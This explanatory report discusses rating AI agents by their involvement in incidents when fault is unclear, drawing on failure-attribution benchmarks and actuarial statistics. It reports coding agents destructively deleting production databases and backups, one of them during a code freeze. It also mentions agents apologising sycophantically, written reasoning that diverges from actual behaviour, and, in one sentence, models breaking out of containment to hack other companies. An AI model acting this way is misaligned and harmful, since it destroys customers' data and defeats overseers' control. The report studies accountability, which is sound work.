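# Judging AI systems by their involvement in incidents when fault cannot be established

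## Involvement, fault and exposure

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a code editor or a database connection, over several steps and with some independence. Companies let agents write software, check one another's work and change systems that customers depend on, and sometimes a loss results. Often nobody can find out whose fault it was, but it is usually still possible to count how many harmful events an agent has been involved in, relative to the amount of work it does. This is a cruder measure than fault, and insurers have long used something similar for drivers. It is less clear how much the measure reveals about an agent's safety, or what an organisation may fairly do based on it.

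### A lost database

In this invented case, a company rents out holiday cottages and keeps its bookings in a live database, with a separate copy for testing. An engineer asks a coding agent to clear old records out of the test copy. The agent writes a short script that takes the database's address from a settings file. A second agent reviews the script and marks it safe at 14:40. A manager reads the review and approves the script at 14:55, and the coding agent runs it through a database tool at 15:00. Because of a defect, when the tool's connection drops, it sometimes reconnects to whichever database it used last. The live bookings disappear, and the newest backup is three weeks old.

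The logs contain the script, the approval and the time of the deletion, but not the address the tool was using, and the engineers overwrote the settings file in their hurry to restore service. Several explanations are therefore possible. The coding agent may have put the live address in the settings file, and the reviewing agent may have missed it. The settings may have been right, and the tool may have reconnected to the wrong address. Or the review may have mentioned the live address and the manager may have skimmed past it, which nobody can check because no one kept the review as it appeared on the manager's screen.

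The loss of the bookings is an *incident*, an event in which harm occurred. If the tool had crashed before deleting anything, it would have been a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda (2024) make the same distinction in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm, and they class near misses separately, as hazards. They count financial loss as harm to property and include incidents that arise from several AI systems interacting. The loss of the bookings is therefore an AI incident under their definition, whichever of the stories is true.

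*Fault* is a judgement that a party's conduct fell short and contributed to the harm, and fault attribution is the process of reaching that judgement. *Involvement* requires only that a party was part of the incident or near miss under a rule fixed in advance, whoever was to blame. Bodies that collect incidents already work roughly this way. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental companies. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, classes the event as an AI incident because the AI system's involvement was explicit and the harm was real. The entry's text, which is itself AI-generated, traces the harm to the agent's action but does not compare the agent's share of the blame with anyone else's.

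A count of involvements means little without a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as miles for a car and tasks or tool calls for an agent. The *involvement rate* is involvements divided by exposure. Suppose the cottage company's coding agent has had two involvements in 4,000 tasks, or 5 per 10,000 tasks. If those tasks took 100,000 tool calls, the rate is also 0.2 per 10,000 calls. The choice of unit can change how agents compare. A rival agent with two involvements in 4,000 tasks but only 50,000 calls has the same rate per task and twice the rate per call, so it looks less safe by the second measure only because it used fewer calls to do the same number of tasks.

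### Where involvement begins and ends

The definition of involvement depends on "a rule fixed in advance", and that rule must specify where involvement stops. Almost anything has some connection to a lost database, including the firm that supplied the electricity. We can add a third agent to the invented case, a customer-service agent that answers questions about bookings. It had an open connection to the live database at 15:00 and had last replied to a customer at 14:57. Each of four plausible boundaries gives the three agents a different set of counts.

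| An agent is involved if it ... | Coding agent | Reviewing agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| acted: sent a command that changed the database | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| was present: had a connection open when the data vanished | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| was active: did any work for the company in the previous 30 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| supplied output on which the manager acted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the time window were 15 minutes instead of 30, the reviewing agent would drop out of the third row. If that agent had one earlier involvement in 20,000 reviews, its rate would be either 0.5 or 1 per 10,000, depending on the choice of window. The manager and the database tool could also have their own rows, because a company that counts only its agents' involvement will tend to find that its problems come from agents.

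A narrow definition of involvement, such as "acted", requires knowing which action did the damage, which is half of the attribution problem. A wide definition, such as "was present", does not require this but includes bystanders. That is tolerable if exposure is measured the same way. If an open connection is enough to make an agent involved, the denominator should include every hour of open connection, even hours without incidents. If a company counts involvement by presence but exposure by commands sent, agents that send few commands will look more dangerous than they are.

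NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving features to report certain crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A vehicle counts as involved if it hits another road user, or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's crash by its steering, braking or other driving. Because an allegation is enough, nobody has to settle whether the vehicle contributed before filing a report. The automation counts as engaged if it was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over, so a system that hands control back to the driver just before impact is still included.

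The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one to which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads", so the duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the event. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the draft guidance interprets "indirectly" broadly enough to include a wrong medical analysis by an AI system that led to harm only after a clinician acted on it. This is the situation in the last row of the table, so the Act would cover the reviewing agent if its review was wrong. However, the system's provider must first establish the causal link, which makes the Act's rule much closer to attribution than the American rule is.

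Several agents can be involved in one incident, so adding up their counts can overstate how many incidents the company had. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* avoids this problem for road deaths by dividing each death equally among the vehicles involved, whoever caused the crash. If one person dies in a three-vehicle crash, each vehicle is assigned a third of a death, and the shares add up to the true toll. Koopman, an engineer with almost 30 years in self-driving car safety, concedes that this will seem unfair both to a vehicle that was not at fault and to the victims of one that was.

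### Why fault so often stays open

One reason to judge AI systems by their involvement in incidents is that investigators cannot reliably establish fault. Attribution fails in at least four ways: the evidence is missing, several causes were each sufficient, the account comes from an interested party, or the verdict arrives years later or never.

Much of the evidence needed to explain an AI agent's failure is private or short-lived. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to test rival explanations, including the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact versions running, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored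 nothing unless the law required it.

The agent's own testimony cannot establish fault either. When asked to explain the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Replit's coding agent had earlier made a similar admission after it wiped a live database during a code freeze, as Fortune (2025) reported. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An agent that had done nothing wrong might well have apologised too. The reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts is better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

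Complete logs would not settle every case. Suppose they showed that the coding agent had written the live address into the settings file, and also that the tool's connection had dropped and reconnected to the live database. Either would have been enough to cause the harm. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without this party's conduct. Here it would have happened even if one of the two had not occurred, so the test clears both parties. In the PocketOS incident, by the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file, the cloud provider allowed the deletion without confirmation, and the backups were stored close enough to the main database to be deleted with it. If any one of these had been different, the company would probably have kept its data, so the same test implicates everyone involved. Researchers have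 measured how accurately people or programs can pick out the responsible agent, but in cases like these it is doubtful that there is a single right answer.

Fault is also hard to establish when the account of an incident comes from a company with a stake in it. In December 2025 an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to TechTarget, anonymous company sources told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Both accounts could be true, since somebody may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have used it destructively. The dispute is over which of these to call the cause. Amazon has a stake in the answer and also holds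 the evidence. It wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The anonymous employees may have their own reasons for talking. Koopman has a similar complaint about driverless cars. After two of one company's robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip, the company blamed the tow truck for carrying it "improperly", and a recall to fix the problem came later.

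Courts are supposed to determine fault, but they are slow. Koopman notes that a verdict on a serious crash can take years, including appeals, and that a settlement typically comes with no admission of blame, which leaves the question of fault open. For AI agents, even the rules on liability are unsettled, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies. A late verdict may be enough for compensation, but it is little help to a deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system to work) that must soon decide whether the agent keeps its access. By the time a court rules, the developer may well have retired the model.

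### Three uses of an involvement rate

An involvement rate is available right away. Three of its uses are worth considering separately because the evidence may support one but not another.

The least demanding use of an involvement rate is as a prompt to investigate. If the reviewing agent's rate is twice that of similar agents, the cottage company can read the agent's last hundred reviews. A false alarm takes some staff time. For this purpose, the rate only has to point to real problems somewhat more often than chance would. NHTSA says its crash reports serve this purpose, letting it identify crashes "warranting further follow-up".

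Forecasting future harm requires more, because past involvement has to predict later incidents, though it doesn't have to explain them. If the company gives its coding agent all the riskiest jobs, the agent's incident rate will be high and will stay high for as long as it keeps those jobs. A forecast based on that rate is therefore sound even if the agent is excellent. The forecast stops being reliable when the company moves the agent to different work or the developer changes the underlying model.

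Penalty is the hardest use of an incident rate to justify. A penalty might mean withdrawing the agent as a sanction, withholding payment from its developer, or marking down the manager who approves too quickly. Any of these is justified only if the rate reflects what the party itself did, beyond the incidents anyone else would have had in the same job. The rate does not meet this condition for the excellent agent with the risky jobs or for the agent that had bad luck twice.

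Cutting an agent off from live data may be a precaution or a punishment, and the log entry will be the same either way. A reliable forecast that the agent will be involved in more incidents justifies the precaution even if the agent is blameless, but it does not justify punishment.

People disagree about how many of these uses a rate that ignores blame can support. Those who would count only at-fault events object that such a rate counts other parties' mistakes against a system. Koopman and others reply that blame is too uncertain to use as a filter, and that avoiding other people's mistakes is part of being safe. It is also unclear how much one can infer about any one agent from a record of two or three events.

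## Experiments on finding which agent caused a failure

If investigators could reliably work out which agent caused a failure, a company could count each agent's faults and would have little reason to count the incidents it was involved in. Since 2025 researchers have been testing whether language models can do this, using failed runs in which several agents worked on a task together. The model receives the transcript, a step-by-step record of what the agents wrote and did, and must name the earliest decisive error and the agent that made it. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success.

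### Agent accuracy and step accuracy

Suppose the cottage company asks a team of four agents what it spent on cleaning in August, and the team answers with July's figure.

| Step | Agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | Asked for the August invoices |
| 2 | Search agent | Opened the July folder and returned those invoices |
| 3 | Calculating agent | Added them up correctly |
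| 4 | Search agent | Labelled the total "August" |
| 5 | Checking agent | Checked the sum but not the dates, and approved the total |

The right answer is the search agent at step 2. A more careful check at step 5 would also have prevented the failure, but step 2 came first. Suppose three programs read this transcript, and one names step 2, another step 4, and the third step 5. Agent accuracy is the share of answers that name the right agent, here two out of three. Step accuracy is the share that name the right step, here one out of three. Agent accuracy is the easier test, because an agent usually acts several times and a program can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

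The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark that researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions released in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts agreed on one agent and one step to blame in each. Of these, 58 are "hand-crafted" and come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists such as a web surfer and a coder. The other 126 are "algorithm-generated", with a program called CaptainAgent putting together a new team of agents for each task. The tasks are questions that take some searching, reading and calculating to answer. To have a model find the error, the researchers tried showing it the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the transcript to narrow the search. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for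 identifying the step.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) puts the original study's step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs at 8.8%. A program that always named the last step, without reading the run, would have scored 12%.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on the Who&When task in October. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of the algorithm-generated runs and 82.1% of the hand-crafted ones, and the right step in 50.8% and 35.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was about as good at finding the step, with 52.4% and 35.7%.

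The test sets seem to have been small. All of the percentages fit whole numbers of transcripts out of 63 and 28, about half of each subset, which suggests that the other half was used to train the probes described below. With test sets of those sizes, Opus 5 would have found the right agent in 42 of 63 transcripts and 23 of 28, and the right step in 32 of 63 and 10 of 28. With only 28 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 64% to 92% for the agent result (82.1%) and 21% to 54% for the step result (35.7%). The older Opus 4.8 found the right step in one more hand-crafted transcript than Opus 5 did.

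*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a second set of results for Opus 5, with percentages that fit the full set of 58 hand-crafted runs. Reading one step at a time, the model named the right agent in 58.6% of the runs and the right step in 25.9%. The prompts may have differed, but I would not put much weight on the 82.1% figure.

Researchers have also built specialised methods around the models. Earlier ones include *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on failures whose causes its makers had established by replaying runs or planting errors. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the wrong final answer and traces back to the steps that supplied the information behind it. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat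 themselves without progress. It keeps up to four candidate errors and asks a language model which correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning anything. Of these methods, the influence-graph method has the highest step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs.

| Accuracy on Who&When (%) | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
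|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, from Liao and colleagues | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Opus 5 alone, from Zheng and colleagues | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Opus 5 alone, from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 58.6 | 25.9 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | 63.8 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o with error-propagation modelling | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

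GPT-4o is a much older model than Opus 5, so a good method can make up for a weaker model. Some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark, though. The error-propagation method includes rules for assigning blame, such as when to blame a plan's author rather than the agent that carried it out, and these may match how Who&When's labellers assign it. With three other models in place of GPT-4o, its step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs fell to about 40%.

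Apart from the result on 28 transcripts, every method in the table identifies the wrong agent in at least a quarter of runs. These methods are accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but they are a poor basis for a penalty.

### What small models encode but do not state

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the information to give the right one. Zheng and colleagues ran seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) over the transcripts and recorded their activations at the end of each step. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the failing step from those activations. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, a probe found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. On the hand-crafted runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

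They also tried to get this information into the model's answers. A model's attention heads determine which parts of the text it draws on. Some heads focus on the failing step, while others have more influence on the answer. Strengthening the link between these two groups raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs to 30.2%.

The probes had an advantage over the prompted models because only the probes learned from labelled examples. A probe can also learn the labellers' habits along with the signs of an error. Even so, the transcripts evidently contain more information about the failing step than the prompted models' answers reflect, so a low score from these models is weak evidence that a failure has no identifiable cause.

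### When experts disagree

Another possible explanation for the low scores is that the tests accept only one answer when several are right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a new benchmark, MP-Bench, which has 289 logs of failed runs from 121 configurations of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts, hired after interviews and trial annotations, independently reviewed every log. For each step, they recorded whether it helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours of expert time.

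All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two experts marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. Experts disagreed partly because they expected different strategies. An analyst who expects an agent to search the web first will see an error where another sees a reasonable attempt to solve the problem with code.

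These figures somewhat overstate how often the main cause of a failure is in doubt. The experts could mark any number of steps, so a strict expert and a lenient one could agree on the worst error and still differ on minor ones. They also had no common standard for a correct approach, because the study was designed to bring out different perspectives.

MP-Bench runs each model three times and ranks the steps by how often the model attributes the failure to them. The score measures how closely this ranking matches the experts', with the top places counting most and 1 meaning a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the automatically generated systems, where random rankings scored 0.31, and 0.44 on the hand-crafted one, where random rankings scored 0.13. From results like these, In and colleagues conclude that earlier low scores came from "biased evaluation assumptions" rather than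 a lack of ability in the models.

Later results on Who&When do not fit that conclusion well. The benchmark still accepts only one step per run, yet step accuracy has risen from 14.2% overall to around half on the algorithm-generated runs and around a third on the hand-crafted ones. If requiring a single answer had been the main problem, better models and methods should not have helped this much. However, the labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Even when several answers count, a score of 0.44 on the hand-crafted system leaves a lot of room for error. But MP-Bench gives a reason to doubt that any method could reach 100% on Who&When, since experts often disagree.

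### Failures without a unique culprit

In some failures, more evidence would not settle which agent was to blame, partly because the answer depends on the rule for assigning blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule from Who&When's. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, the decisive error is that agent's failure to catch it, because until then the run could still be saved. Under this rule, the culprit in the cleaning example is the checking agent at step 5, if checking dates was part of its job. The rule could also move the blame for the lost bookings from the coding agent to the reviewing agent.

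Several independent errors can also spoil the same run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When. In 26 of them, the model found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. If either fault was enough to cause the failure on its own, as with the two sufficient causes of the lost bookings, no single step is decisive. No human has yet checked these annotations, so the figure of 26 is provisional.

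The cause may also lie outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the software running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the raw transcripts, so it does not depend on the AI annotations. Who&When's labels attribute four of the 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the web surfer. Some of those agents may have ruined the task before the filter cut off the orchestrator. But if a company counted faults from such labels, its web surfer could get a bad record partly because of a fault in the software running the agents.

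Finally, a run can fail because the task was left unfinished. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures by a customer-service agent that changes bookings and orders in a database. They replayed each run to find the first change after which the correct result was no longer possible. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had such a verifiable decisive step. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marks the point where it stopped. The share with a verifiable decisive step was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks with the same model, and 87.4% for telecoms tasks with a different model. Each run had only one agent, so only the step was uncertain. In a team, any of several agents might have continued the task, so it would also be unclear which agent caused the failure.

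### Failures with a culprit that is hard to find

Other failures have a definite cause that the available methods miss, and researchers can study these by creating them. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs that its creators made by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so each run has at least one known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs out of its tests because, it reports, models now find the cause in almost every one. The multi-agent runs remain a useful test, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A few runs also have several acceptable answers, as *DeFA* (2026) notes.

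Attributing failures is hard partly because information is missing. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from its transcripts, which show what the agents produced but not everything they were shown. They collected 220 failures with full records, including the agents' instructions and inputs. With outputs alone, their best method that did not rerun the system found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With full records, these figures rose to 66% and 30%. Step accuracy reached 33% when they reran the system from a suspected step to see whether a correction helped.

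Full records and a definite rule seem to help people too. The experts who labelled these 220 failures agreed fairly well even before they discussed the uncertain cases. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The MP-Bench experts had a different task, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but the lack of a common rule probably caused some of the disagreement in MP-Bench.

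*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that in 42.1% of its method's mistakes, the method never detected the true error, and in 40.1%, the true error was on the final shortlist but the method chose another candidate. The first group seems to reflect the difficulty of the task, while the second may include some ambiguous failures, where more than one answer on the shortlist was defensible.

Rerunning a failure is the most direct test of what caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring a saved state, changing only the suspected part of the agent's history, and letting the agent continue. This is difficult because an incomplete saved state can also change what happens next. When they restored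 24 saved states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low failure rate and 20 at a higher one, because the saved states left out the position of the random-number generator. Including it removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, so the mismatch would have been easy to miss.

Hard cases and ambiguous ones therefore need different remedies. For a hard case, a company can keep fuller records, use a better model or rerun the failure. These steps won't settle an ambiguous case, such as whether to blame the agent that made a mistake or the one that should have caught it. For an ambiguous case, the company has to assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong or accept that several parties share the fault. It can also count involvement without deciding who was at fault. An investigator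 may not know at first which kind of case it is. If opinions converge as evidence comes in, the case was probably hard rather than ambiguous.

### Failed tasks and harmful incidents

Nearly all of these experiments use failed tasks, not incidents. A wrong answer to a research question in a test environment hurts nobody. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no agent took any action that touched a shared or outside system.

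Attribution could be easier for real incidents because some, such as the deletion of a database, have a clear moment when the harm becomes irreversible, while many failed tasks do not. But investigators who know which command deleted the bookings at 15:00 would still have to find out who put the wrong address in the settings file, if anyone did. Real incidents also tend to leave poorer records than a benchmark, and they often involve people. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied had no human participants, so they can't show how well a method would work for judging the manager who approved the script.

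## What a count of involvements can reveal in theory

When investigators cannot reliably tell which agent was at fault, a company can still count the incidents each agent was involved in. The cottage company's coding agent was involved in two over 4,000 tasks, which could mean it is careless or was unlucky. Statisticians worked on the same problem with factory workers a century ago.

### Bad luck and unequal risk

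Accident proneness is an individual's tendency to have more accidents than other people with the same exposure. A list of workers who had several accidents does not prove that it exists, because some people will have several by chance alone. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, therefore first calculated what chance alone would produce. They divided the period into moments too short for anyone to have two accidents in one, and assumed that everyone had the same tiny chance of an accident in each moment, whatever had happened before. The number of accidents per person then follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that a person has y accidents is e^(−λ) λ^y / y!, where λ is the average number per person.

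In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If people differ in their underlying risk, those differences add to the variance. So when the variance of the counts exceeds their mean, something besides chance is probably affecting them.

One of Greenwood and Yule's examples covers almost 650 women who worked on six-inch shells for five weeks.

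| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all had equal risk | Expected if risks differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 or more | 26 | 8 | 21 |

Equal risk fits badly. Too many women had no accidents, and three times as many as expected had at least three.

The last column comes from what statisticians now call the gamma-Poisson model. Each woman has her own constant λ, and her accident count follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. Across the workforce, λ follows a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities that can put most people at low values and a few at much higher ones. Two numbers, a and b0, determine the curve, which has mean a/b0 and variance a/b0². The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution. Kwong, Kuan and Peck (1976) also got their best fit to drivers' accident counts with this distribution,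 in *Longitudinal Study of California Driver Accident Frequencies I*. Greenwood and Yule said they chose the gamma curve for "practical convenience", and that no objective evidence favoured it over other skewed curves.

A good fit does not prove that the women differed from the start. One accident might make the next more likely, for instance by leaving a worker nervous, which statisticians call contagion. Greenwood and Yule also worked out formulas for contagion and thought that in reality both contagion and unequal risk would operate. Some contagion models produce exactly the same negative binomial distribution as unequal risk, so we cannot tell the two apart using totals from a single period. Contagion could also occur in an AI agent if a botched repair after one incident left settings that caused the next.

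Following the same individuals over time is more informative. Venter, in *Effects of Variations from Gamma-Poisson Assumptions*, suggests checking how people with no insurance claims in one period do in the next. If they have no fewer claims than everyone else, the individuals are probably all similar in risk, however widely their counts varied. If they have fewer, the size of the difference shows how much weight a clean record deserves.

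### Weighing an agent's record against its fleet

Insurers need to turn an individual's record into a forecast, and the record is often short. In *The Theory of Experience Rating*, Whitney uses the example of a machine shop that wants insurance against injuries to its workers. The insurer knows the average rate for machine shops and this shop's own history, and the two usually differ. Whitney reasoned that the shop's history should count for more if the shop is large, or if machine shops vary a lot in how dangerous they really are. If all shops were equally dangerous, any difference between their records would be due to luck, and the insurer should charge them all the same.

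Actuaries call this balancing credibility weighting. In the gamma-Poisson model, the estimate for an individual with y involvements in E units of exposure is

(a + y) / (b0 + E).

The formula treats the group's experience as an earlier record of a involvements in b0 units of exposure, and adds the individual's own record to it. Fitted to the munitions figures, it predicts about 0.3 accidents in the next five weeks for a woman who had none and about 1.3 for a woman who had three.

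Suppose a company runs a fleet of coding agents with an average of 2 involvements per 10,000 tasks, and the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 1. If E is in units of 10,000 tasks, then a = 4 and b0 = 2, so it is as though every agent began with four involvements in 20,000 tasks.

| Agent's record | Raw rate per 10,000 tasks | Weight on its own record | Estimated rate per 10,000 tasks |
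|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10,000 tasks | 0 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 2 in 4,000 tasks | 5 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 5 in 10,000 tasks | 5 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 50 in 100,000 tasks | 5 | 83% | 4.5 |

The last three agents have the same raw rate, but their estimates range from 2.5 to 4.5. The weight on an agent's own record is E/(b0 + E). This equals the share of the variance in counts that comes from real differences between agents. Among agents with 10,000 tasks each, chance adds 2 to the variance and real differences add 1, so the weight is a third. At 100,000 tasks each, chance adds 20 and real differences add 100, so the weight is five sixths.

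The estimates are uncertain. Under this model, an agent with two involvements in 4,000 tasks has a raw rate two and a half times the fleet average, but still has about a 35% chance of being safer than that average. At the same raw rate, the chance is about 15% for an agent with five involvements in 10,000 tasks and negligible for one with 50 in 100,000. Two events are therefore a reason to look more closely at the cottage company's coding agent, but only weak evidence that it is worse than others.

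The same weighting holds without assuming a gamma curve or a Poisson distribution. Buhlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, showed that the best weighted average of an individual's record and the group's average gives the record a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of periods observed. The constant k is the average variance of an individual's results from one period to the next, divided by the variance between individuals' true averages. In the fleet example, with 10,000 tasks as a period, k is 2/1 = 2, the same as b0.

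Buhlmann assumed that each individual's risk stays constant, but a developer can change an agent's risk overnight by updating the model behind it. Venter describes a remedy by Gerber and Jones that lets each individual's true rate move by a random amount between periods and gives older results less weight. Suppose an agent in the example has completed two batches of 10,000 tasks. If its true rate is constant, each batch gets a weight of 25%. If the true rate moves between batches with a standard deviation of about 0.7, the older batch gets 21% and the newer one 37%. This works for gradual drift, but after a complete change of model, the old record may have almost no bearing on the new agent.

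### When blameless involvements add information

The counts discussed so far include every involvement. A company could instead count only those in which investigators found the agent at fault, and it is not obvious which count would reveal more about the agent.

Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, considered how to select people for jobs such as flying, where a pilot's first severe accident is often the last, so the employer has to rely on records of lighter accidents. They assumed that each person has a single level of proneness, and that the person's expected number of accidents of each kind is a fixed multiple of it. Under this assumption, the total number of light accidents predicts severe ones as well as a breakdown by kind does, and including more kinds always improves the prediction.

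If faulty and blameless involvements both rose and fell with one underlying proneness, a company could add them together and ignore blame. Bates and Neyman, who made this assumption, called it very strong. They compared their full model with data on workers' illnesses and injuries and bus drivers' accidents. In ten comparisons, it fitted well or passably in five and poorly in the other five. The assumption is also doubtful for AI agents because some involvements have nothing to do with the agent. If the database tool reconnects to the wrong database, for example, the bookings disappear whichever agent is using the tool.

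The following derivation allows for such events. It is new to this report but uses only standard statistics. Let h be the contributed rate, the part of the involvement rate that the agent's own behaviour adds, and let b be the background rate, the part that any agent doing the same work would have (b is unrelated to b0). Let q be the share of the agent's contributions that investigators recognise as fault. Assume that incidents occur independently, that the company knows b and q, and that investigators never blame the agent for a background event.

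Over E units of exposure, the company should expect (h + b)E involvements, of which qhE will be findings of fault. It can estimate h in two ways:

- Divide the number of fault findings by qE. Because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, the variance of this estimate is h/(qE).
- Divide the number of all involvements by E and subtract b. The variance of this estimate is (h + b)/E.

A smaller variance means a more precise estimate, and statisticians measure the information in a count by the reciprocal of this variance. Per unit of exposure, fault findings provide information of q/h and all involvements provide 1/(h + b). The total is therefore better when

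h/(h + b) > q.

The left side is the share of involvements to which the agent contributed, and the right side is the share of its contributions that investigators recognise. Dropping the involvements judged blameless removes noise, but it also discards every contribution that the investigators missed. The total is the better measure when this loss outweighs the reduction in noise.

The company can also keep both counts separately. Involvements without a finding of fault occur at a rate of (1 − q)h + b, and they provide information of their own, so the two counts together provide

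q/h + (1 − q)²/((1 − q)h + b).

The second term is never negative, so having both counts is at least as good as having fault findings alone. It is also at least as good as having only the total, because the total is their sum.

Suppose the agent contributes 3 involvements per 10,000 tasks and the background rate is 2. The agent then contributed to 60% of its involvements.

| Information about h per 10,000 tasks | Investigators recognise 40% of contributions | Investigators recognise 80% |
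|---|---|---|
| Fault findings only | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| All involvements added together | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Both counts kept separately | 0.228 | 0.282 |

When investigators recognise only 40% of contributions, a company that relies on fault findings needs 50% more tasks than one that counts every involvement to reach the same precision. When they recognise 80%, the company that counts every involvement needs a third more tasks.

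Keeping both counts is best in each case, and the formula shows how much a blameless involvement should count. Its weight, relative to a finding of fault, is the probability that the agent contributed to it after all. With 40% recognition, the rate of unrecognised contributions is 1.8 and the rate of background events is 2, so a blameless involvement should count for 1.8/3.8, or about half as much as a finding of fault. With 80% recognition, it should count for about a quarter as much. If there were no background events, it would count in full, which agrees with Bates and Neyman's result.

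Nobody has measured q for AI agents in real incidents. The attribution experiments are only a rough guide to it, because they required a single culprit, whereas an agent can contribute to an incident without being its main cause. Investigators also sometimes blame the wrong party. If they recognise 80% of the agent's real contributions but also wrongly blame it for 40% of background events, the information in fault findings falls from 0.267 to 0.200, the same as in the total count. A low q may be one reason why Gebers (1999), in *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk*, found that total accidents predicted drivers' later accidents better than culpable ones did.

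### Unknown background rates

The derivation assumes b is known, but in practice a company would have to estimate it. Any error in b shifts the estimate of h by the same amount. If the company thinks the background rate is 2 per 10,000 tasks and it is really 3, it will overstate the agent's contribution by 1 per 10,000, however much data it collects.

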